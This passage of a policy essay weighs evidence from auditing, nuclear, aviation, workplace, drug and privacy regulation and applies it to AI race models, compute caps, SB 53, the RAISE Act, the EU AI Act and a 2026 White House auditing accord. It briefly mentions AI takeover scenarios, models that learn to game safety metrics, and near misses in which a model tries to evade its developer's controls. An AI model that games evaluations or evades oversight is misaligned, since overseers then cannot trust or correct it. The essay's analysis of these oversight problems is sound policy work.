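This evidence bears directly on Hadfield and Clark's proposal for licensed private regulators, whom AI developers would choose and pay. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that private inspection can work if the inspected firm neither picks nor pays the inspector. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied factories that had to hire private pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid the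 fee from a common fund and rechecked some readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

The best evidence against a race to the bottom comes from nuclear power, where an accident could be catastrophic. From the late 1990s, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from utilities with state-regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

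Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at these reactors with how it changed at the ones that utilities kept. This removes the effect of anything that altered safety across the whole industry. The two groups had similar safety records beforehand. An earlier version of the study, in Hausman (2013), *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, gives these estimates of the effect of a sale:

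| Measure | Change after a sale |
|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes, which suggest a malfunction | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator | −35% |
| Total radiation exposure of workers | −25% |

The estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare, but they still rule out even a moderate increase in such events. Meanwhile the reactors produced more electricity, which gave them more opportunities to malfunction.

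Hausman (2014) offers an explanation on a London School of Economics blog. Running a reactor costs much less than its electricity sells for, so every day of a shutdown is expensive. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, a month's closure costs its owner $21.6 million. A regulated utility might have recovered part of that loss from its customers, but a company in a competitive market cannot.

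This incentive depends on the regulator, since unsafe reactors are expensive mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut them down. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker safety rules. The owner of a plant that is about to close also has less future profit to protect and might skip repairs, just as the banks Keeley studied took more risks when their charters lost value. Nobody can observe the risk of a meltdown directly, so Hausman measures small failures and assumes that they rise and fall with that risk.

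The sales also did not create a race. Competition gave the owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running, but an owner cannot take customers from a rival by finishing repairs first, and no company earns a reward for reaching some level of output before the others.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had a reason to hurry, because its European rival Airbus had announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet, in December 2010. Boeing responded in 2011 by fitting new engines to its 737 instead of designing a new plane. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings led to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

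*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the US House transportation committee, concluded that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if pilots needed simulator training to fly the new model, so it had a financial reason to present the plane's flight-control software as a minor change.

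The FAA was supposed to catch such problems, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of these employees. The panel also found that information about the software reached the FAA in fragments, so officials struggled to recognise its importance. Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the plane best, but it also means that employees of the company that wants to sell the plane are checking its design.

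After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the planes could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

A single case cannot show that competition caused the accidents. Airbus faced the same rivalry, and the A320neo had no comparable disaster. Boeing was not indifferent to the cost of failure, which it estimated at more than $18 billion by January 2020. If its managers had foreseen that loss, a redundant sensor would have been an obvious bargain. The case does show that a firm under pressure can harm itself badly by misjudging a risk, and that a regulator that depends on the firm's information may make the same mistake.

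### What workplace inspections achieve

Many inspections follow a recent accident at a workplace. Injuries often fall after a bad year anyway, so comparing a workplace before and after an inspection can make inspections look more effective than they are. California's safety agency avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some dangerous workplaces to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

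Levine (2012) told Congress that the study found injuries fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. About 4 percent of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also found no loss of jobs or sales, though it could not rule out a fall in sales of up to 8 percent.

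The same researchers then studied a larger federal programme that chose workplaces by lottery. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that the sample included 13,251 workplaces. Serious injuries fell by 3 percent at the workplaces the lottery selected, and by 4 percent at the four-fifths of them that inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed statistical significance. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 serious injuries on average, so each injury prevented cost taxpayers roughly $4,250, not counting employers' spending on improvements.

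The published article, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9 percent. The smaller figure may understate the effect because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had passed over, which made the two groups more alike. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most.

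Other evaluations of the same programme disagree:

- Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces on either side of the injury rate that triggered an inspection. They found that an inspection prevented about 1.6 serious cases per 100 full-time workers, mostly in manufacturing.
- Cave, Dieterle and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of OSHA's SST Program Using a Randomized Controlled Trial Design*, found no significant effect in a randomised trial of 2,520 workplaces or in a comparison of 7,045 workplaces above and below the threshold. The Department of Labor funded the evaluation. Practical problems had left the trial too weak to detect an effect of moderate size.

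Together, the studies suggest that inspections reduce injuries modestly and at low cost. But the studies measure the effect of enforcing existing rules, not the effect of having them. If a factory installs machine guards because it might be inspected, it is safer even if no inspector comes. These comparisons leave out that benefit, and also the cost of rules that firms obey without an inspection.

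### What drug approval costs

In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that a new medicine worked before they could sell it. They already had to show that it was safe. The new law also removed the 180-day limit on how long the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to object.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of drugs with a new chemical formula fell from an average of 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 drug law, Peltzman built a model of drug development using data from before 1962. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law.

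Fewer new drugs would have been a good result if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been deceiving doctors before the 1962 law, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth, and fallen faster than they did after the law. He found too little of this to justify the loss of useful drugs. He estimated that the net cost to patients equaled a 5 to 10 percent tax on their spending on medicines.

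Peltzman's estimate has serious weaknesses. The model relies on only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In the model, market conditions account for that earlier fall, but according to a later reassessment published by the Cato Institute, it is unclear how much of the slowdown the FDA caused. The calculation also leaves out any lives the law saved by keeping dangerous drugs off the market. A comparison with Britain gives Peltzman some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many between 1966 and 1971.

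In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for faster decisions. *Cost-benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 from drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. Reviews were faster because the FDA had more staff, not because it lowered its standards, so the result supports a better-funded regulator at least as much as a weaker one.

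More recent work has also found that delays in approving drugs do substantial harm. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) calculates that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Mulligan also identifies a harm that Peltzman missed, which is that patients waiting for an approved drug may turn to untested treatments. In the market for generic drugs, the paper finds that easier entry discouraged innovation, but Mulligan estimates that the gains from competition were larger.

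The FDA has relaxed its requirements for some types of medical device but not others, which makes it possible to test the effects of looser regulation. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) finds that innovation increased, especially at small firms, without an increase in severe injuries or malfunctions. These events declined for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability. Rogers concludes that technical standards and the threat of lawsuits can replace some review before sale.

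Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* discusses an earlier version of the study. When the FDA moved devices out of its strictest category, the number of new ones rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5, but Fiedler describes the safety results as mixed and "somewhat noisy". The gain in innovation is therefore better established than the absence of harm. The FDA also presumably chose devices it already understood well, so the result is weak evidence about relaxing the rules for a new and unfamiliar technology.

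### Drivers who take more risks

A safety rule can also fail because people respond to it by taking more risks. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman examined the equipment that the US government began requiring in new cars in the 1960s, such as seat belts and padded dashboards. Engineers expected it to prevent many deaths. Peltzman argued that drivers who felt safer would drive faster or less carefully. If a device makes each crash 20 percent less likely to kill the people in the car, but drivers have 25 percent more crashes, just as many people in cars die as before, and pedestrians are in more danger.

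Peltzman projected road deaths from earlier trends and found that the rules had not reduced the total. The time-series data suggested that fewer people died in cars but more pedestrians died, as the theory predicted. As in the drug study, these results depend on a forecast of what would have happened without the rules. Comparisons between states did not show the same shift in deaths towards pedestrians.

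*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) had better data than Peltzman, because seat belt use became mandatory at different times in different American states. It found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had claimed, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more careless. People sometimes respond to protection by taking risks, but the later evidence does not support Peltzman's conclusion that this response cancels the whole benefit.

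### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is a privacy law, but it shows what a broad rule can do to a digital market with many small firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half.

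Janssen and colleagues argue that halving the number of new apps removes some future successes, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. The loss therefore matters even though many of the apps that disappeared had few users. Using their model, they estimate that consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps in the long run. This estimate excludes any gains from better privacy, so it does not show whether the law was worthwhile overall. The study also had no comparison group of similar apps that the law did not affect.

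*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. Websites were more likely to keep large suppliers, including Google and Facebook, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Most of these effects had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention. Early measurements of a rule's harm to competition can therefore overstate the lasting harm.

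### How far these industries resemble AI

The table compares AI with several of these activities on four features that affect whether markets and regulators can learn from failure. AI has two rows because a chatbot's everyday mistakes have little in common with a catastrophe.

| Activity | How often things go wrong | Can people trace the harm? | Can they measure safety? | Worst single failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
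| Flying | About 3 accidents per million departures in the early 1980s | Usually | Yes, from accident records | Hundreds of deaths |
| Vehicle testing | Daily | To a false test, but not from there to an illness | Yes, by repeating the test | Slightly dirtier air |
| Nuclear power | Small faults often, meltdowns very rarely | Usually to the plant | Only for small faults | Land that people must leave for decades |
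| Factory work | Often | Yes | Yes, from injury records | Deaths at one site |
| New medicines | Side effects often | Often only with statistics | Largely, through trials | Many injured patients before withdrawal |
| AI: everyday errors | Constantly | Often | Partly | Limited and usually correctable |
| AI: catastrophes | None so far | Perhaps not | Not reliably | Irreversible, possibly extinction |

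The vehicle-testing result probably applies best to AI. An AI developer that hires an evaluator wants to pass, and the people a dangerous model would hurt are mostly third parties. The size of the effect will differ, because AI has a handful of specialist evaluators rather than thousands of garages, and an evaluator that doesn't depend on its clients' fees has less reason to be lenient. But the Gujarat experiment suggests that assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a common fund would make their reports more trustworthy.

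The nuclear result applies to AI failures that quickly cost a developer money. A company whose model goes offline or deletes customers' files loses sales, so competition should make it more careful about such faults. The result does not apply to a model's hidden ability to help someone build a weapon, because that ability costs the developer nothing until somebody uses it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make hidden dangers expensive for a plant's owner by closing the plant, but the outside assessors now working at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot stop a release.

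The findings about money are harder to apply to AI. A developer that depends on its next round of investment may resemble one of Rose's small airlines. By Keeley's reasoning, a company worth $1 trillion should be cautious because it has so much to lose. However, Keeley's banks were not competing for a prize only one could win. If a developer expects to lose most of its value unless it stays ahead, a high valuation gives it reason to hurry as well as to be careful.

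Inspections would probably help with ordinary AI harms, such as leaked data or bad medical advice, where inspectors can see whether a company has fixed the problem. Nobody could confirm in the same way that inspections prevent catastrophes, because there are only a few frontier developers and no catastrophes to count. Rose's sample contained nearly 1,000 accidents, and the average effect of profit was still barely detectable. Levine and colleagues needed hundreds of workplaces where people were often hurt.

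The drug and app studies support the claim that approval and compliance costs reduce the number of new products, and that small firms are often the most affected. Their percentages don't apply to AI, because a law that covers every business with an app is a poor guide to one that covers only the few companies building the most powerful models. The drug studies describe harm that falls mainly on the patients who take the drug, and a company can stop selling a drug that turns out to be dangerous. Peltzman's balance of costs and benefits would be very different for a product that could kill people who never used it and that nobody could recall.

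Irreversibility limits the comparison most. Airlines became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules afterwards. Even so, regulators did not ground the 737 MAX after its first crash. To prevent a disaster that could happen only once, regulators would have to learn from smaller failures, as they do with nuclear power, without knowing how well those failures predict the large one.

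## Whether rules for AI raise safety, and at what cost

Governments have written most of their rules for AI since 2024, so there is not yet a record of their effects comparable to that for airline or medicine regulation. Economists have worked out in theory which kinds of rules should raise safety and which could lower it, but the laws now in force only partly follow their advice.

### Rules for makers and rules for adapters

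A company that builds a general-purpose model often sells access to others, which adapt it for, say, a hospital or a law firm. A government can set safety rules for the maker, the adapters or both. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a weak rule for adapters alone can make the final product less safe than having no rule, even though regulating adapters looks sensible because they deal with the customers.

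In their model, the maker invests in safety first and the adapter then adds to it. Each pays for its own work, but they share the revenue. Revenue rises with safety because customers pay more for a safer product. A rule sets a minimum level of safety.

Suppose each point of safety brings in $1.6 million, which the two companies split equally, and adding *x* points costs a company 0.016*x*² million dollars. Adding 25 points costs $10 million, and adding 50 costs $40 million. Without a rule, each company stops at 25 points, because another point would cost it more than the $0.8 million it would earn. The profits in the table are in millions of dollars.

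| Rule | Maker adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Adapter must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 6.4 |
| Maker must reach 50 and adapter 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

A minimum of 40 lowers the product's safety to 40 from the 50 it reaches without any rule. Under the rule, the adapter will bring the product up to 40 even if the maker does nothing. By doing nothing, the maker saves $10 million and loses only $8 million in revenue, so it leaves all the work to the adapter, which does just enough to comply.

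In this example, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 backfires. A minimum above 50 would raise safety, but the adapter would do all the extra work and might give up the product if the minimum were too high. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires whenever two conditions hold: costs rise with the square of the work, as they do here, and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. The proof excludes cases where work on safety makes performance much more expensive, or the reverse. A rule that applies only to the maker never backfires in their model.

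The last row of the table shows how a rule can help both companies. Another point of safety earns them $1.6 million together, but the one that pays for it gets only $0.8 million, so both stop adding safety too early. If the maker voluntarily raised its safety to 50 points, the adapter would still add only 25, and the maker's profit would fall from $30 million to $20 million. A rule that binds both assures each company that the other will do its part. By Coase's reasoning, a more detailed contract between them might achieve the same thing if each could check the other's work.

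In Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbot supplier, a minimum standard either raises safety or leaves it unchanged, whether it applies to the supplier or to the agencies. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to the simpler costs they assume and to their leaving out competition and bargaining among the companies. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the split of revenue stays the same if the maker leaves more work to the adapter. In Tsoy's, the agencies negotiate their fees after the supplier has chosen its safety spending, so a supplier that leaves them more work can't charge them as much.

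In Tsoy's model, a strict standard lowers profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the supplier out of the market. A subsidy for the supplier's safety work would raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers would have to fund it. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement.

Neither model includes harm to outsiders, so neither is enough to determine how strict a rule should be. In both, a rule that applies only to the maker doesn't reduce safety. A legislature that can't tell which model is more accurate therefore has good reason to include the maker in its rules, and to require enough of it that it can't leave the safety work to others.

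### Policies that change the race

Minimum standards don't remove the reward for reaching AGI first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used their model of the race to examine policies that might remove it, and found that the results depend heavily on how many firms are racing.

Limits on computing power are the clearest example of a rule that can raise or lower safety, depending on the number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the race is so crowded that even the eventual winner should expect to lose, extra resources also make AGI more dangerous, so a limit improves safety. With fewer firms, extra resources make AGI safer because firms use part of them for safety work, so a limit reduces safety. The number of firms at which the effect reverses depends on the size of the prize and the danger, which nobody has measured, so a government that rationed chips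 could make matters worse without knowing it.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. Consolidation makes the race slower and safer in this model, though it has the usual disadvantages of monopoly. In Polborn's earlier model, however, going from four developers to two would make the race more dangerous.

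Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety before speed. It would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful, but only if it stayed cautious. A government that feared losing to another country might order the project to hurry, which would add another competitor to the race.

Binding commitments can help too. If one firm convinces its rivals that it will move more slowly, they slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. Gan expects much less from such commitments. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model if one developer or all three limit the share of their computing power used for capability research. Without a limit, the chance is 75 percent.

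| Limit on capability research | One developer complies | All three comply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

A single developer's restraint achieves less than a third of what the common rule would, because its two rivals produce most of the danger. They still want the prize and may not slow down at all. With three developers, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company is worth without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's standard case it is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals respond only if the developer cuts back drastically.

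A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last either, since each could gain by breaking it. The limit has to bind them.

### Why more safety research can speed up the race

A government could require more safety work instead of limiting speed. Gan considers a rule that makes every developer devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent. With the extra safety research, a month's delay prevents less harm, but the reward for developing AI early stays the same, so developers raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power.

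The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would have fallen to about 46 percent, by Gan's formulas, if developers had kept their old speed, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction. With the same safety research and a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

The developers in this calculation use 25 percent of their computing power for safety and 75 percent for capability research, which leaves none for customers. This is possible because Gan's model leaves out revenue from customers. A real developer needs that revenue to pay for the race, so it would probably speed up less. Even with the full speedup in the model, the requirement removes more danger than one developer halting almost completely.

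Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that better safety research may not stop the two firms in their model from racing, even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can. They also note that restraint is easier to sustain if firms bear some of society's losses, which is a reason to combine liability with other policies.

Based on Gan's model, one alternative to a speed limit would be for every developer to publish its capability discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace the common rule would set. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some discoveries secret. Foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse the discoveries could also read whatever the companies did publish.

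The most concrete proposal for a speed limit comes from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplied several of Gan's inputs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the figures. Companies would then shift computing power from capability research to customers and safety, under a cap of 15 percent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

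Gan's formulas give a similar figure. A common limit of 10 percent would delay the end of the dangerous period by about ten months.

### What current rules require

California, New York, the European Union and the White House have each chosen a different mix of disclosure, safety duties and voluntary promises. California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's is the RAISE Act.

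| Rule | Main failure it addresses | Who has to comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from January 2026 | Missing information | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan, report on new models and serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Missing information | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
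| AI Act: general-purpose models, from August 2025 | Missing information and third-party harm | Developers that supply the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models | Document models; for the most capable, test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act: high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Third-party harm | Companies that supply or use AI for purposes such as hiring | Manage risks, check data, keep humans in charge | Same |
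| White House accord, September 2026 | Missing information, some third-party harm | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, a safety team, outside auditors, board oversight | None |

None of these rules limits how fast a company may develop AI.

SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own plan for catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its plan. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. A large developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Google and xAI both released models in 2025 before publishing safety reports, and a large developer that did the same with a model covered by SB 53 would now risk a fine. So the law can stop developers from skipping disclosure to compete with rivals. But a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less in its plan, which is a serious weakness if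 competition already discourages ambitious promises.

New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The final law drops this ban and largely follows California's approach, though it adds a state office to oversee developers.

The fines in both states are tiny compared with what a developer could lose by waiting. In Gan's example of a race for a $300 billion prize, taking a month longer than rivals costs a developer $5.5 billion. At that rate, a $1 million fine equals the loss from about eight minutes of delay. A fine that size may be enough to make a company publish a document it has already written, but it would not make a company hold back a valuable model, though neither state requires that.

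The European Union can impose much larger penalties. For a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover, a fine of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion, or about eight days of delay at the same rate. The European Commission can also restrict or recall a general-purpose model, which neither state law allows. But the Act doesn't require official approval before release, so the Commission may have to act after the danger has spread.

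The EU's rules for high-risk uses are further behind. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed technical standards, but the bodies writing them missed their August 2025 deadline, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. It also reports that public bodies on both sides of the Atlantic have mostly not yet defined what legal terms such as accuracy and human oversight require in practice.

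In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed most of these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay spares companies the cost of complying with rules nobody has properly specified, but people harmed by high-risk systems must wait longer for protection. For now, the EU has duties for the makers of general-purpose models but few for the companies that adapt them, which is the reverse of the arrangement that backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model.

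The same amendment banned apps that create fake intimate images of real people, and the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that the ban took effect in December 2026. This is an unusually direct response to a third-party harm. The apps' customers want the images and the victims have no say in the sale, so neither better information nor more competition would help the victims. Lawmakers could also describe the harm precisely enough to prohibit it, which they can't yet do for most catastrophic risks.

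### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

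Under the accord, each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to check their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. An internal team makes sure these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee provide further checks. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

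The companies had no deadlines until they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that they must have their internal teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies set January dates for board reviews. Each company therefore has to choose its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due.

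Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still spend as much as it likes on capability research and gains as much as before by arriving early. A law that made the same four measures compulsory would not limit that spending or reduce that gain either. The accord could lower the danger by increasing safety work, but Gan's calculation, in which 25 percent of computing power goes to safety, suggests a limit to what this can achieve without a common rule on speed. The accord doesn't require companies to devote any particular share to safety.

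There is still a good case for the audits. In Gan's model, developers know how dangerous their AI systems are, but real developers may be too optimistic. An auditor that found a hidden danger could give a company its own reason to delay, even if the prize stayed the same. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well monitoring and oversight work. Audits could also prepare for a cap on capability research, which nobody could enforce without checking how companies use their computers.

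Whether the auditors will find such dangers depends partly on who hires them, and under the accord each company hires its own. New York drivers choose the garage that tests their car, and Gujarat factories once chose their pollution auditors. Both arrangements encouraged lenient reports. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so a careless auditor might keep its good reputation.

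In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) says the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is fair. The six companies could let a third party assign their auditors and pay them from a common fund, as researchers did in Gujarat. The companies would not have to reveal secrets to one another.

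### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimates of compliance costs are for the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that bringing a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 into compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500.

The Brussels think tank CEPS, which led the study behind the proposal, put the cost for the same system at €29,277, or about 17 percent of the system's value. That estimate assumes the company had not already done any of the required work. Accuracy tests, robustness tests and human oversight make up almost two thirds of the total. The Commission reached a lower figure partly because it assumed that companies already did some of the work, and because it counted human oversight as a separate cost to the system's users.

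CEPS also estimated that a company without a quality-management system would have to pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. This hardly matters to Google, but it could use up the money a small start-up would have spent on an engineer or two.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the CEPS study to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected that its 17 percent figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies starting from nothing. All these figures are forecasts made before the Act was final, so they are a better guide to which companies will struggle than to the actual cost.

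The estimates also have little bearing on frontier developers, whose duties are different. If complying with SB 53 took 40 employees at $500,000 each, it would cost $20 million a year, or 0.1 percent of a $20 billion annual budget. If ten developers each spent that much, the total of $200 million would be less than 0.1 percent of the $285.9 billion in US private AI investment that Stanford HAI counted for 2025.

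Such a law would be worth having if it prevented 20 deaths a year, at the usual value of $10 million per life, or if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 5,000. Both thresholds are low, but a law would not meet either if it produced only documents.

Delay could cost a developer far more than paperwork, though the loss would be much smaller if the rule applied to everyone. Gan's developer would lose $5.5 billion from a month's delay if it alone were held back, but only $0.5 billion if its rivals were delayed too. Neither figure includes the cost to customers.

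SB 53, the RAISE Act and the accord don't impose a waiting period, so they create little friction for large developers, and the objection that regulation is mostly friction is weak for those companies. Critics could more reasonably say that these rules might not achieve anything. The friction objection is stronger against the EU's high-risk duties, which will cover many smaller companies and some products that are already reasonably safe.

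### Whether anyone has measured the benefit

No study has yet measured whether any of these rules has made AI safer. New York's law has not taken effect, the EU has postponed its high-risk duties, and the accord's first deadline is at the end of December 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) found that evidence on voluntary measures is also limited.

Researchers will find it hard to measure SB 53's effect on safety, even after several years. The law applies to most leading American developers at once, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with, and the models change every few months. Researchers could more easily check whether companies publish safety reports on time. That would show whether the companies obey the law, but not whether their models are safe.

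In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026), the business academics Burcu Esmer (Wharton School) and Bugra Ozel (University of Texas) propose that governments build a standardised system for tracking AI's harms, with independent verification. Supporters and opponents of regulation could both use the figures, which should eventually show whether a law reduced harm or only added paperwork.

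Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, warns that a measurement problem could undermine new reporting requirements in the EU, New York and Colorado. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already has a catalogue of thousands of AI harms, but the total doesn't show how often AI causes harm unless we also know how much people use it. For example, if serious errors by medical chatbots rose from 200 to 300 a year while consultations rose from 10 million to 30 million, the error rate would have halved despite the additional errors.

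A reporting law can also increase the count of reported harms just by getting companies to report harms they used to keep quiet. Independent verification would help with both problems, since the companies hold the usage figures and have an interest in how the rate turns out.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* points out that once a measure becomes a target, companies and their models learn to do well on it without necessarily becoming safer. This is a serious problem for tests before release. Records of actual harm are harder to manipulate, though a company could still argue that its model didn't cause an injury, or make incidents difficult to report.

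Statistics of this kind would work for harms that happen often enough to count, such as bad medical advice, fraud and fake images, but they could not show that a rule had prevented a catastrophe. A tracking system could record near misses, such as a model that tried to evade its developer's controls. But nobody knows how often near misses lead to something worse, which is also a problem for Weil's proposal to charge for them.
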